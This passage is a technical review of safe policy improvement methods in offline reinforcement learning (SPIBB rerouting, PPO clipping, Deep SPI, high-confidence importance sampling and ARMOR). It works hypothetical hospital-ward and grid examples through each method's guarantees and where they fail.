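*Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus, 2018) derives the limit from the standard error of an average. If a state occurs $N(x)$ times in the data, about $N(x)\,\pi_b(a\mid x)$ of those records show action $a$. The standard error of the action's estimated value is therefore $\sigma/\sqrt{N(x)\,\pi_b(a\mid x)}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the returns that followed it. The ward has 198 records of the standard treatment and two of the drastic one. If returns vary equally after both treatments, the standard error for the drastic one is about ten times as large.

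These errors do harm only where the new policy differs from the old one. Suppose that, by the estimated values, the new policy looks at least as good as the old one in every state. Then

$$\rho(\pi,P^*)-\rho(\pi_b,P^*)\ \ge\ -\sum_x d_\pi(x)\sum_a \varepsilon(x,a)\,\big(\pi_b(a\mid x)-\pi(a\mid x)\big),$$

where $d_\pi(x)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $x$ under the new policy and $\varepsilon(x,a)$ is the true value of the action minus its estimate. Sarafian and colleagues call the double sum the improvement penalty. For a given state and action, the variance of its term is proportional to

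$$\frac{1}{N(x)}\cdot\frac{\big(\pi(a\mid x)-\pi_b(a\mid x)\big)^2}{\pi_b(a\mid x)}.$$

The second fraction is 98 if the drastic treatment goes from 1% of mornings to 100%, and 0.0025 if it goes from 1% to 1.5%. The standard deviation of the term is 198 times smaller in the latter case. If the new probability of an action is $c$ times the old one, the fraction equals $\pi_b(a\mid x)(1-c)^2$, so limiting $c$ keeps the fraction small for every action.

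Their method, Rerouted Behavior Improvement, keeps $c$ between a lower and an upper limit, for example 0.5 and 1.5. It starts by giving every action the lower limit times its old probability. It then raises the probability of the action with the highest estimated value to as much as the upper limit times its old probability, then does the same for the next best action, and continues until the probabilities add up to 1.

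In the ward, this raises the use of the drastic treatment from 1% to 1.5% of mornings, because the two lucky records make it look better. The true return falls from 53.8 to 53.5, whereas plain optimisation of the estimated model lowers it to 11.0. But small steps limit the loss only if new evidence arrives between them, since ten steps based on the same two records would raise the share to 58%.

The method doesn't need visit counts, but the variance still depends on $N(x)$. The method lets the policy change as much in a state with two records as in a state with two million. Sarafian and colleagues limit the variance of the penalty, but they don't prove a guarantee with a stated slack and probability.

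### What PPO's clipping leaves open

Many deep learning programs already discourage large policy changes. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, does so by clipping. It uses an action's advantage, which is its estimated value minus the policy's average value in that state. If the advantage is positive, raising the action's probability improves PPO's objective until the new probability is $1+\epsilon$ times the old one. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective until the new probability is $1-\epsilon$ times the old one. Moving the probability further in the same direction leaves the objective unchanged.

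As a result, the objective can have many equally good solutions, some with very large ratios. The four-action state from the SPIBB example illustrates this with $\epsilon=0.5$.

| Action | Estimated value | Old policy | Rerouting (0.5 to 1.5) | A PPO optimum | Another PPO optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
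| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

In the last column, action 1 has a ratio of 5.5, although its estimate comes from only three visits. The solution a program finds depends on where it starts and how it searches. A limit on total variation (half the L1 distance between the old and new action probabilities) has a similar weakness, because a limit of 0.25 would allow the ward to go from 1% drastic treatment to 26% in one step.

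### Learning from human players

Sarafian and colleagues tested these limits on recordings of people playing four Atari games, with roughly 1,000 episodes per game. They trained one network to imitate the players' average behaviour, which served as the old policy, and another to predict the return after each action. They then applied one improvement step and measured the scores.

| Method | Ms. Pac-Man | Qbert | Montezuma's Revenge | Space Invaders |
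|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 3,024 | 3,401 | 1,436 | 634 |
| Imitation | 1,519 | 8,562 | 1,761 | 678 |
| Rerouting, ratios 0.5 to 1.5 | 1,550 | 12,123 | 2,379 | 709 |
| Rerouting, ratios 0 to 2 | 1,565 | 14,494 | 473 | 675 |
| Total variation up to 0.25 | 1,352 | 5,089 | 390 | 573 |
| PPO, $\epsilon=0.5$ | 1,528 | 14,089 | 388 | 547 |

Rerouting with ratios from 0.5 to 1.5 beat imitation in all four games. The total variation limit, which allows every policy that this rerouting limit allows and many more, did worse than imitation in all four. PPO and rerouting with a lower limit of 0 both collapsed in Montezuma's Revenge. Sarafian and colleagues conclude that a method should never remove an action entirely, because a wrong estimate may make a good action look bad.

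The gains in Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders are only 2% and 5%, and one final score per game cannot show how often the method fails. The other methods' losses in Montezuma's Revenge are much too large to dismiss for these reasons.

In another experiment, the agent collected new data as it learned. Rerouting beat Ape-X, which always prefers the action with the highest estimate, in 7 of 12 games and tied in one. This test provides little evidence on whether the ratio limit works as a safeguard, because the agent's policy also reserved 10% of its probability for the action that seemed best. This can raise an action's probability from almost 0 to 10% in one step.

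### A world model judged by its average error

Florent Delgrange, Raphaël Avalos and Willem Röpke combine a ratio limit with a learned world model in *Deep SPI*, released in 2025 and presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their agent collects data with its current policy, changes the policy a little, then discards the data and collects more, rather than starting from a fixed dataset. The baseline at each update is the policy that just collected the data.

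An encoder $\phi$ turns each input, such as four game frames, into a compressed state. The policy sees only the compressed state. A world model predicts the reward and the next compressed state, and two losses measure its errors:

$$L_R=\mathbb{E}\,\big|R(x,a)-\bar R(\phi(x),a)\big|,\qquad L_P=\mathbb{E}\;W\big(\phi P^*(\cdot\mid x,a),\ \bar P(\cdot\mid\phi(x),a)\big).$$

$\bar R$ and $\bar P$ are the world model's predictions, and $\phi P^*$ is the true distribution of the next compressed state. Both averages are over the states and actions that occur under the current policy.

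$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It suits continuous states better than the L1 distance. For example, the two helicopter positions 0.1 apart had an L1 distance of 1.9, but their Wasserstein distance is 0.1. If there are finitely many compressed states, all at distance 1 from one another, $W$ is half the L1 distance.

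Assumption 1 of the 2016 paper limits the error at every state-action pair, while these losses limit only the average error. In the ward example, half the L1 distance is 0.5 for the drastic treatment and 0.005 for the standard one. The doctors use the drastic treatment on 1% of mornings, so each treatment contributes about 0.005 to the average. The average loss is therefore only about 0.01, even though the model is badly wrong about the drastic treatment.

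### Two ways to go wrong

*Deep SPI* illustrates this danger with an environment of four regions. In the starting region, one action leads towards a place where every step gives a reward of 1. Another action, which the old policy almost never takes, leads to a region where every reward is negative. The world model wrongly predicts a reward of 20 somewhere in that region, so the best policy in the model goes straight there. Suppose the true reward at that place is −1 and the old policy spends one step in 10,000 there. The error of 21 then adds only 0.0021 to the average reward loss, so correcting it in training would barely reduce that loss.

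The other failure comes from the encoder. From a starting state, the agent usually reaches state A, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it reaches state B. The old policy takes the same action in both and earns nearly the same, so the encoder maps both to one compressed state. A different action earns 2 in A and $-2/\varepsilon$ in B, which is $-20$ when $\varepsilon=0.1$.

If the old policy has tried this action ten times, there is a 35% chance that all ten trials were in A, which makes the action look excellent. The policy cannot distinguish A from B, so it must switch to the action in both or in neither. Always taking the action earns $0.9\times2-0.1\times20=-0.2$ on average, which is worse than the old policy. Separating the two states would fix this, but nothing in the old policy's data would train the encoder to do so.

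In both examples the harm comes from a large policy change. Delgrange and colleagues therefore require the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one to lie between $2-C$ and $C$, for a constant $C$ between 1 and 2. If the old policy never takes an action, its probability must stay at zero. They prove in Theorem 1 that repeated updates under this rule never lower the policy's value and eventually reach the optimum, if there are finitely many states and actions, every state keeps occurring in the data and the advantages are exact. The later theorems cover learned models and need a tighter ratio limit.

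### Where the limit of 1/γ comes from

Let $D$ be the largest ratio of a new to an old action probability. In each state, compare the value of the new policy in reality with its value in the world model, and let $G$ be the average size of this difference over the states that the old policy visits. The new policy takes no action more than $D$ times as often as the old one, so its average one-step errors in those states are at most $D$ times the measured losses. The same applies to the difference that remains at the next state, because one step of the old policy leaves its long-run distribution over states unchanged. Therefore

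$$G\ \le\ D\,(L_R+\gamma K_V L_P)+\gamma D\,G,$$

where $K_V$ converts an error in the predicted compressed state into an error in value. If $\gamma D<1$, this gives

$$G\ \le\ \frac{L_R+\gamma K_V L_P}{1/D-\gamma}.$$

If $D$ is $1/\gamma$ or more, the inequality does not limit $G$. The new policy might then concentrate on badly modelled states faster than discounting reduces their importance.

Safety concerns the return from the start of an episode, not an average over states. If episodes last $\bar T$ steps on average under the old policy, one step in $\bar T$ is a reset, so the difference at the start of an episode can be up to $\bar T$ times the average difference.

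### Theorem 3 and its assumptions

Write $\bar M$ for the world model. Theorem 3 applies this argument to the new policy and to the old one, whose ratio to itself is 1:

$$\rho(\pi,P^*)-\rho(\pi_b,P^*)\ \ge\ \rho(\pi,\bar M)-\rho(\pi_b,\bar M)-\zeta,$$

$$\zeta=\bar T\,\Big(\frac{L_R}{\gamma}+K_V L_P\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{1/D-\gamma}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

The true gain is thus at least the gain in the world model minus $\zeta$. The theorem needs the following conditions.

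- Every episode eventually ends, both in reality and in the world model, and the encoder never confuses the end of an episode with another state.
- The discount factor is above 0.5.
- Nearby compressed states have similar expected rewards and similar next states under the new policy. Two Lipschitz constants, $K_R$ and $K_P$, state how fast these can change with distance. $K_P$ must be below $1/\gamma$, and $K_V=K_R/(1-\gamma K_P)$.
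- The largest ratio $D$ is below $1/\gamma$, the ratios also respect the lower limit $2-C$, and both policies use the same set of actions in each state.
- The encoder does not change during the policy update.

The number of states does not appear in $\zeta$, and no state has to occur twice. This answers the objection that counting fails for images, since a program can measure an average loss on screens that never repeat.

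The value of $\zeta$ can still be very large. Take a discount factor of 0.99, a largest ratio of 1.005, a mean episode length of 1,000 and a combined loss $L_R/\gamma+K_VL_P$ of 0.001. Then

$$\zeta=1000\times0.001\times\Big(\frac{1}{1/1.005-0.99}+\frac{1}{0.01}\Big)\approx199+100=299.$$

With rewards of at most 1 in absolute value, returns lie between −100 and 100, so the guarantee allows any possible drop in return. Reducing $\zeta$ to 10 would require a combined loss of about 0.00003.

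A smaller policy change would not be enough. If the new policy is identical to the old one, the true difference is zero, but the formula still gives 200. The proof bounds the model's error for each policy separately and adds the two bounds, so errors shared by both policies do not cancel. The separate test that Petrik and colleagues rejected has the same problem.

A combined loss of 0.001 is also hard to reach. If both Lipschitz constants are 1, $K_V$ is 100, so the transition loss must be below 0.00001. In the Atari experiments, Delgrange and colleagues build the reward and transition networks so that their outputs cannot change faster than their inputs. But the constants in the theorem also depend on the policy. If the policy acts differently in two neighbouring compressed states, the expected reward can differ sharply between them even if the reward network is smooth.

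### Measuring the losses from samples

$L_R$ and $L_P$ are exact averages, which nobody knows. Theorem 5 in the appendix replaces them with estimates from a sample, for world models with finitely many compressed states. We can calculate the sample it needs for the same example, with rewards of at most 1. To estimate $\zeta$ to within 10, with probability 95%, the formula in the proof requires about 530 trillion transitions. (The printed theorem has some of the factors inside the logarithm, where the proof has them outside.)

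This number does not grow with the number of possible images, unlike the $10^{16{,}992}$ visits per pair that the 2016 formula requires, but it is still far more samples than any experiment could collect. The sample must come from the current policy, so every update needs a new one. The proof also assumes that the transitions are independent and that the world model has not trained on them, but consecutive game frames are not independent.

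Theorem 4 concerns the encoder. It limits how much the values of two states can differ when their compressed states are close:

$$|V^\pi(x_1)-V^\pi(x_2)|\ \le\ K_V\,d\big(\phi(x_1),\phi(x_2)\big)+\varepsilon,$$

where $V^\pi(x)$ is the new policy's return from $x$ and $d$ is the distance between compressed states. This holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for states drawn from the old policy's data, where

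$$\delta=\frac{4\,(L_R+\gamma K_VL_P)}{\varepsilon\,(1/D-\gamma)}.$$

With the numbers above and $\varepsilon=10$, $\delta$ is about 0.08. So for about 92% of draws, two states that share a compressed state differ in value by at most 10. A state that the old policy rarely visits, like the dangerous state in the example with A and B, can be among the exceptions.

### What fresh data cost

Unlike SPIBB and the 2016 method, *Deep SPI* needs new data from the real environment after every update. This is because it uses an average model error instead of error bounds at every state-action pair, and the average is informative only about policies close to the one that produced the data.

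This is easy in a game, but in the ward the doctors would have to treat patients under each new policy before the next change. With a discount factor of 0.99, the ratio limit is about 1.0101, so the drastic treatment could go from 1% of mornings to at most 1.0101% in one update. Doubling its share would take about 69 updates. Over that time the doctors would record many more outcomes and could discover that the treatment is dangerous, which they could never learn from old records with two lucky outcomes.

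The guarantee also covers each update separately. Each update may lower the return by up to $\zeta$ relative to the previous policy, and that lower return becomes the baseline for the next update. Over 69 updates, the permitted loss relative to the original doctors is the sum of the 69 values of $\zeta$.

### From the theorem to an algorithm

Enforcing a strict ratio limit in a neural network is difficult, so the practical algorithm, DeepSPI, uses PPO's clipping. Its two losses are the same kind that DeepMDP, an earlier method by Carles Gelada and colleagues, uses to train its encoder. The policy acts on compressed states, so any change to the encoder can change what the agent does. If the losses were simply added to PPO's objective, reducing them could therefore push the policy past the ratio limit even if PPO's own part of the objective did not.

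DeepSPI instead subtracts the losses from the advantage of each transition:

$$U=A-\alpha_R\,\ell_R-\alpha_P\,\ell_P,$$

where $A$ is the advantage, $\ell_R$ and $\ell_P$ are the model's errors on that transition and $\alpha_R$ and $\alpha_P$ are small weights. PPO's objective then uses $U$ in place of $A$. The clipping now applies to the losses too, so they stop rewarding a change once the ratio leaves the permitted range. As the example with four actions shows, this removes an incentive to go further but does not prevent it.

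*Deep SPI* describes the Atari results as retaining the theoretical guarantees, but the guarantees do not apply because the experiments do not meet the conditions of Theorem 3. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, the theorem requires a ratio below 1.0101. The clipping parameter is 0.1, so PPO rewards changes up to a ratio of 1.1. At that ratio, $1/D-\gamma$ is negative and the theorem gives no bound. A ratio of 1.1 would require a discount factor below 0.91. The theorem also assumes a fixed encoder, while DeepSPI updates the encoder, the world model and the policy simultaneously.

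### The pixel maze

A small maze tests whether DeepSPI avoids merging states that need different actions. The agent sees the maze as an 84-by-84-pixel image. Near the start, the environment sends it to an upper corridor with probability 0.8 or a lower one with probability 0.2. Each corridor has five cells, and every step to the right earns a reward of 1. In the last cell, the agent can also go up, which earns about 5.3 in the upper corridor and loses about 47 in the lower one.

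| Behaviour in the last cell | Return from the start |
|---|---|
| Up in the upper corridor, right in the lower one | 8.0 |
| Right in both | 4.8 |
| Up in both | −1.1 |

An agent whose encoder merges the two last cells can get a return of at most 4.8. Over ten runs, PPO merged them and reached a median return of 4.8, while DeepSPI kept them apart and reached about 8. Both encoders could represent only 256 compressed states.

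This is good evidence that DeepSPI can learn a distinction that PPO misses. It does not show how much the ratio limit contributed, because PPO had no world model and used its default clipping. A comparison with DeepMDP, which has the same prediction losses but does not clip them, would have separated the effect of the ratio limit from that of the world model.

The maze experiment is closer to the theorem than the Atari games are, because Delgrange and colleagues set its clipping parameter to $1/\gamma-1$. The upper end of PPO's clipping range is then $1/\gamma$, the ratio at which $\zeta$ becomes infinite. A guarantee would need the ratio to stay strictly below $1/\gamma$, which clipping does not ensure.

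### The 57 Atari games

The main experiment covers 57 Atari games with random disturbances. At each step, the game repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.3, and each episode begins with up to 60 frames in which the agent does nothing. Delgrange and colleagues ran DeepSPI, PPO and DeepMDP eight times on every game.

For each update, the agent plays 128 copies of the game for 8 steps each. PPO programs often use 8 copies for 128 steps, which gives the same 1,024 transitions. *Deep SPI* uses more copies because, according to its conference slides, a few long runs are too similar to one another to train a good world model, and many short ones cover more situations.

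DeepSPI had better aggregate scores than both other methods. *Deep SPI* charts these scores without printing the values. Its appendix reports that DeepSPI improved on PPO in 41 of 61 games, although the benchmark has 57. With either total, DeepSPI would win this many games less than 1% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

Part of DeepSPI's advantage may come from tuning. Delgrange and colleagues searched for the best loss weights and the best type of transition model for DeepSPI. They left PPO at its default settings and gave DeepMDP the settings chosen for DeepSPI. A DeepSPI run took 62 minutes, compared with 60 for DeepMDP and 17 for PPO.

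These scores measure performance rather than safety. The game-by-game comparison with PPO uses each method's highest median score during training, so a policy that later collapsed would keep its earlier score. A test of safe improvement would record how often an update lowered the true return and by how much, as Laroche and colleagues did with the worst 1% of runs on their grid. Delgrange and colleagues could have measured this by playing the games with each policy before and after an update.

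DeepSPI's world model predicted transitions more accurately than DeepMDP's. Its transition loss was lower by 0.14 on average (95% interval 0.06 to 0.22), while the reward losses did not differ significantly. That difference is about 14,000 times the transition loss of 0.00001 needed in the example for Theorem 3, so the losses in these games are probably much too large for an informative guarantee.

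Theorem 3 is about policies chosen for their gain in the world model, but DeepSPI learns its policy from real transitions and uses its world model only to shape the encoder. A variant called DreamSPI is closer to the theorem's case, because its policy learns from eight-step sequences generated by the world model. DreamSPI learned sensible behaviour in several games, but its median score over all games was below those of the other methods. Delgrange and colleagues attribute the lower score to limited data, since the world model can train only on transitions the current policy has just collected.

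## Guarantees that do not count states: reweighted trajectories and sets of models

*Deep SPI* avoids counting states, but it needs fresh data after every update. Other methods also avoid counting states but can use old data. One tests a new policy directly on recorded trajectories, without a model of the environment. Another starts with a list of candidate models and keeps all those that fit the data well.

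### Reweighting recorded trajectories

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, estimate the return of a new policy by importance sampling. Each recorded trajectory $\tau$ gets a weight that says how much more likely the new policy $\pi$ is to produce it than the baseline was:

$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid x_t)}.$$

The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel out of the weight. Multiplying each recorded return by its weight and averaging gives an estimate whose expected value is the true return of $\pi$.

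In the ward, 98 of the 200 recorded mornings ended with the patient still there, so the other 102 each ended a stay. If all the stays are complete, the records cover 102 patients. Suppose the two who got the drastic treatment got it on their first morning. The doctors choose it 1% of the time, so under the policy "always drastic" these two patients each have a weight of 100. All the others had the standard treatment at least once, so their weight is 0. The estimated return is $2\times100\times100/102=196$, almost twice the largest possible return. The estimate would be right on average over many datasets, but the estimate from a single dataset can be far off.

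Thomas and colleagues therefore accept a policy only if a lower confidence bound on its return is at least as high as a number the user chooses, normally the baseline's return. They rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and cap each weighted return at a value $c$. With $n$ trajectories, the bound is

$$\bar Y-s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\bar Y$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the capped values. For the drastic treatment, the bound is negative whatever the cap, while the baseline's rescaled return is 0.77. The test rejects the treatment that plain optimisation recommended for everybody.

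This bound is cautious, so Thomas and colleagues also try a t-test, which assumes that the average is roughly normal, and a bootstrap, which resamples the data 2,000 times. They call both "semi-safe" because their assumptions are reasonable but false. On synthetic data with a similarly skewed distribution, the first bound was never wrong in 100,000 trials at each sample size. The bootstrap was wrong about 5% of the time, which matched the allowed error rate.

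The algorithm uses one fifth of the trajectories to choose a single candidate and the rest to test it, so that the test is independent of the search. If the candidate fails, the algorithm reports that it found no solution, and the baseline stays in place.

This guarantee does not require any state to occur twice, because the weights depend only on action probabilities. The policy could therefore act on camera images, or on single frames that leave out relevant information. But the baseline's action probabilities must be known, and a hospital can only estimate how its doctors choose. The baseline's return is also uncertain: with 102 patients, the standard error of their average return is about 7 points on the scale from −100 to 100.

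The t-test needs a lot of data to accept a small improvement. For example, always giving the standard treatment raises the ward's return from 53.8 to 54.5. Even if the hospital knew the baseline's return exactly, the test would need about 29,000 patients to have a 50% chance of accepting this change.

### What ignoring the states costs

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives an example with one state and two actions. The baseline picks between the actions at random, and the new policy always takes the first. A recorded trajectory has a positive weight only if the baseline took the first action at every step.

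| Steps | Share of trajectories that match | Weight of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1 in about a million | about a million |
| 50 | 1 in about $10^{15}$ | about $10^{15}$ |

Suppose the data contain 1,000 trajectories of 20 steps. The chance that any of them matches is about 0.1%, so the estimated return is almost certainly 0. Yet the same data show the first action about 10,000 times in the only state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that is enough to estimate the action's average reward to within 0.014 with 95% confidence. Importance sampling cannot combine these records because it treats each sequence of actions as a separate case.

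The growth is also hard to notice in data. In an example in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the variance of the weights is 2.8 after 4 steps, 256 after 16 and 5.8 billion after 64. But the variance estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower after 64 steps than after 32, because the trajectories with enormous weights were too rare to appear in the sample.

This error is harmless for safety. Rescaled returns are never negative, so missing a few trajectories with huge weights makes the new policy look worse than it is. The usual result is that the method rejects good policies.

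If no action becomes more than $C$ times as likely, the weight after $H$ steps is at most $C^H$, so small policy changes can still be tested. With the ratio limit of 1.0101 that *Deep SPI* requires at a discount factor of 0.99, the weight can reach 2.7 after 100 steps and about 23,000 after 1,000. According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), no method can in general avoid an exponential dependence on the horizon when there are very many states, unless it makes further assumptions. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) reports that confidence sets from another technique, conformal prediction, also become more conservative over longer horizons.

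### Tests on short problems

Thomas and colleagues tested their method on a grid of 16 squares, on Mountain Car and on an advertising problem built from a large company's data. Mountain Car has continuous states, and the task is to rock a car with a weak engine out of a valley. With the cautious bound, the method produced a safe improvement from 900 trajectories. It needed only 400 when cross-validation limited how far the candidate could move from the initial policy.

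They also ran the method repeatedly, using each accepted policy to collect the next data. This keeps the weights small because each new candidate only has to resemble a recent policy. With the bootstrap, this version could improve on the initial policy after as few as 50 trajectories. It wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases in Mountain Car and never in the other two problems, compared with a permitted rate of 5%.

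Those error rates come from a version that reuses old test data, which weakens the guarantee after the first policy change. The results are still encouraging for short tasks, but the grid's episodes had at most 10 steps, and an Atari game can last for thousands.

One can avoid the exponential growth by weighting individual state-action pairs by how much more often the new policy visits them. In the example with one state, this ratio is 2 for any number of steps. But the ratio depends on which states the policy reaches, and therefore on the transition probabilities. Estimating it when states are images requires some assumption about how different states are related.

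### The 2016 objective with a different set of models

A list of candidate models can supply such an assumption. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, present a method called ARMOR, which starts from a class $\mathcal M$ of models that the user considers possible. It measures how badly each model fits the data by a loss $\mathcal E(M)$, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded next states, plus a term for errors in the rewards. It keeps every model whose loss is within $\alpha$ of the lowest:

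$$\mathcal M_\alpha=\Big\{M\in\mathcal M:\ \mathcal E(M)-\min_{M'\in\mathcal M}\mathcal E(M')\le\alpha\Big\}.$$

It then solves

$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M\in\mathcal M_\alpha}\big(\rho(\pi,M)-\rho(\pi_{\text{ref}},M)\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, which plays the role of the baseline. This is the objective of Petrik and colleagues with $\mathcal M_\alpha$ in place of $\Xi$.

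| | 2016 method | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| What it maximises | Worst-case gain over the baseline | Worst-case gain over the reference policy |
| Models it considers | All models within an error bound at every state-action pair | All models in a chosen class that fit the data nearly as well as the best one |
| Condition for safety | The true model is within every bound | The true model is in the class and fits nearly as well as the best one |

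The proof of safety is also the same. Bhardwaj and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, earlier guarantees of this kind held only when the baseline was the policy that collected the data. This overlooks the 2016 method, whose guarantee holds for any baseline but only with a finite table of states. ARMOR adds a way to build the set of models when there are too many states for a table.

In the ward, suppose the standard treatment's probabilities are known and the class contains two models of the drastic treatment. The optimistic model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 for going home, staying and dying, and the other gives the true probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. After two patients have gone home, the models' losses differ by $2\ln(0.9/0.5)=1.2$, which is less than $\alpha=\ln(2/0.05)=3.7$, so both models stay in the set. Any change to the baseline would do worse than the baseline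 under one of them, so ARMOR keeps the baseline, as the 2016 method did. The true model would be removed from the set only after seven patients in a row had gone home, which has a probability below 1%.

### Why the number of states drops out

The value of $\alpha$ in this example comes from a short proof in the ARMOR paper. Take any model $M$ and divide the probability that it gives to the recorded next states by the probability that the true model gives to them. Under the true model, the expected value of this ratio is 1 (or less, if $M$ allows outcomes that cannot happen), because the probabilities in $M$ add up to 1. By Markov's inequality, the ratio exceeds $|\mathcal M|/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/|\mathcal M|$, where $|\mathcal M|$ is the number of models. Adding up over all the models gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

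$$\max_{M\in\mathcal M}\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{data}\mid M)}{\Pr(\text{data}\mid P^*)}\ \le\ \ln\frac{|\mathcal M|}{\delta}.$$

If the rewards are known, $\alpha=\ln(|\mathcal M|/\delta)$ is large enough to keep the true model. The argument compares whole models, so it doesn't depend on the number of states or on whether any state repeats.

The same logarithm appears in the error bound for the best-fitting model. Jiang and Xie bound that model's squared L1 error, averaged over the states and actions in the data, by a constant times $\ln(|\mathcal M|/\delta)/n$ for $n$ recorded transitions. They do not state the constant, so the following figures set it to 1, with $\delta=0.05$.

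| Class of models | Logarithm | Transitions for a typical error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 candidate models | 9.9 | 990 |
| All tables for 25 states and 4 actions, with 100 levels per probability | about 11,000 | about 1.1 million |
| All neural networks of one design with a million 32-bit weights | about 22 million | about 2.2 billion |
| All tables for images of 84 by 84 pixels, with 4 actions and 100 levels | about $10^{33{,}986}$ | about $10^{33{,}988}$ |

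These are totals for the whole dataset, not visits per state-action pair. With 1,000 candidate models, 990 transitions are enough whether there are 25 states or $10^{16{,}993}$. For the network, the number of transitions needed is large but finite, and it depends on the number of weights rather than the number of possible images.

The class reduces the amount of data needed by ruling out many models in advance. Suppose someone knows that a move in the grid of 25 squares succeeds with the same unknown probability everywhere, and that failed moves divide among the other directions in known proportions. The class then needs only 99 models, one for each whole-number success rate from 1% to 99%. If 750 of 1,000 recorded moves succeeded, the remaining models have success rates from 70% to 80%. The true rate is 75%, so each of these models has an L1 error of at most 0.1 in every square, including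 squares that the data never reached. For the same bound, the 2016 count formula requires about 500,000 moves, with 5,000 visits to each of the 100 state-action pairs.

### When the class is a full table

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, analyse a closely related method that maximises the worst-case return instead of the gain. When they apply their theorem to a class that contains every possible table of transition probabilities, the logarithm becomes roughly $|X|^2|A|$ times a smaller logarithmic factor, so the guarantee again depends on the number of states.

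*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar threshold for ARMOR, $\alpha=c\,|X|^2|A|\ln(1/\delta)$, with an unspecified constant $c$. If $c=1$, the threshold is about 7,500 for the grid with $\delta=0.05$.

The threshold limits a model's total loss, so a model that fits well everywhere else can have all of its allowed loss at one state-action pair. Even if that pair appears 3,700 times in the data, the set still includes models that differ from the observed frequencies there by an L1 distance of about 1.7. The count formula gives an informative bound after only 13 visits. For small problems with no known structure, bounding the error separately at each pair therefore gives much tighter limits.

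### If the true model is missing

The guarantee requires the true model to be in the class, an assumption called realizability. Suppose one square of the grid has a slippery floor where moves succeed only 10% of the time, and 1% of the recorded moves start there. The overall success rate falls from 75% to about 74%. The method keeps models with success rates near 74%, which is far too high for the slippery square. A new policy that relies on that square can do much worse than the reference. More data would not help, because every model in the class uses the same success rate for all squares.

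A larger class could include the true model. If every square has its own success rate, there are $99^{25}$ models, and the logarithm rises from 7.6 to 118. The user must therefore weigh a better chance of including the true model against the need for more data. The data cannot fully settle this choice, because two models that differ only in states outside the data fit equally well.

A model class that is only approximately right gives a weaker guarantee, and "approximately" needs a strict definition. Suppose a model is correct except that it gives probability 0 to an event that happens once in 10,000 steps. Its L1 error is only 0.0002, but once the event occurs in the data, its loss is infinite and the method discards the model. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest requiring the log probabilities to be close for every possible transition, or smoothing the loss.

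### What the data must cover

Uehara and Sun prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, their policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\rho(\pi^\dagger,P^*)-\rho(\hat\pi,P^*)\ \le\ \frac{c}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^\dagger)\,\ln(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{n}}$$

for every comparison policy $\pi^\dagger$, where $c$ is a constant. The coefficient $C(\pi^\dagger)$ measures coverage. For each model in the class, it compares the average squared error on the path of $\pi^\dagger$ with the average squared error on the data, and it is the largest such ratio. If $\pi^\dagger$ is the policy that collected the data, $C$ is 1. The theorem then gives safe policy improvement with the right-hand side as the slack $\zeta$.

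For the policy that always gives the drastic treatment, $C$ can reach 100, because that treatment makes up only 1% of the doctors' decisions. But the model class can make up for missing data. In the grid with one unknown success rate, $C$ is 1 for every policy, because a model with the wrong rate is equally wrong everywhere.

The slack is still large for neural networks. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1, $C=1$ and $c=1$, a slack of 10 requires about 10 million transitions for a class of 1,000 models and about 22 trillion for the network with a million weights.

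ARMOR's safety guarantee requires no coverage. Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five cells, where the agent starts in the middle. The reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. All the data come from a policy that goes left, while the reference policy goes right. A method that maximises the worst-case return goes left, because the data contain nothing about the right side. ARMOR goes right, because one model that fits the data has a large reward at the right end, and under that model any policy that goes left has a much lower return than the reference policy.

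ARMOR would also go right if the right end were really worth nothing. It would then miss the 0.1 but do no worse than the reference. Coverage matters only for improving on the reference. A second theorem shows that ARMOR can compete with any policy the data cover, provided the data also cover the reference policy.

### Policies that ARMOR cannot improve

Running ARMOR again on the policy it produced guarantees no further gain. More generally, Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that ARMOR cannot improve any policy that is optimal under some model in the set. No other policy does better under that model, so no change has a positive worst-case gain.

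Suppose the ward already gave everybody the drastic treatment, and the set of models included the one estimated from the two lucky records. "Always drastic" is optimal in that model, so ARMOR would keep it. This is correct for ARMOR's objective, since the records do not rule out that the treatment is excellent. But whether a hospital ends up with a good policy depends heavily on the policy it starts with.

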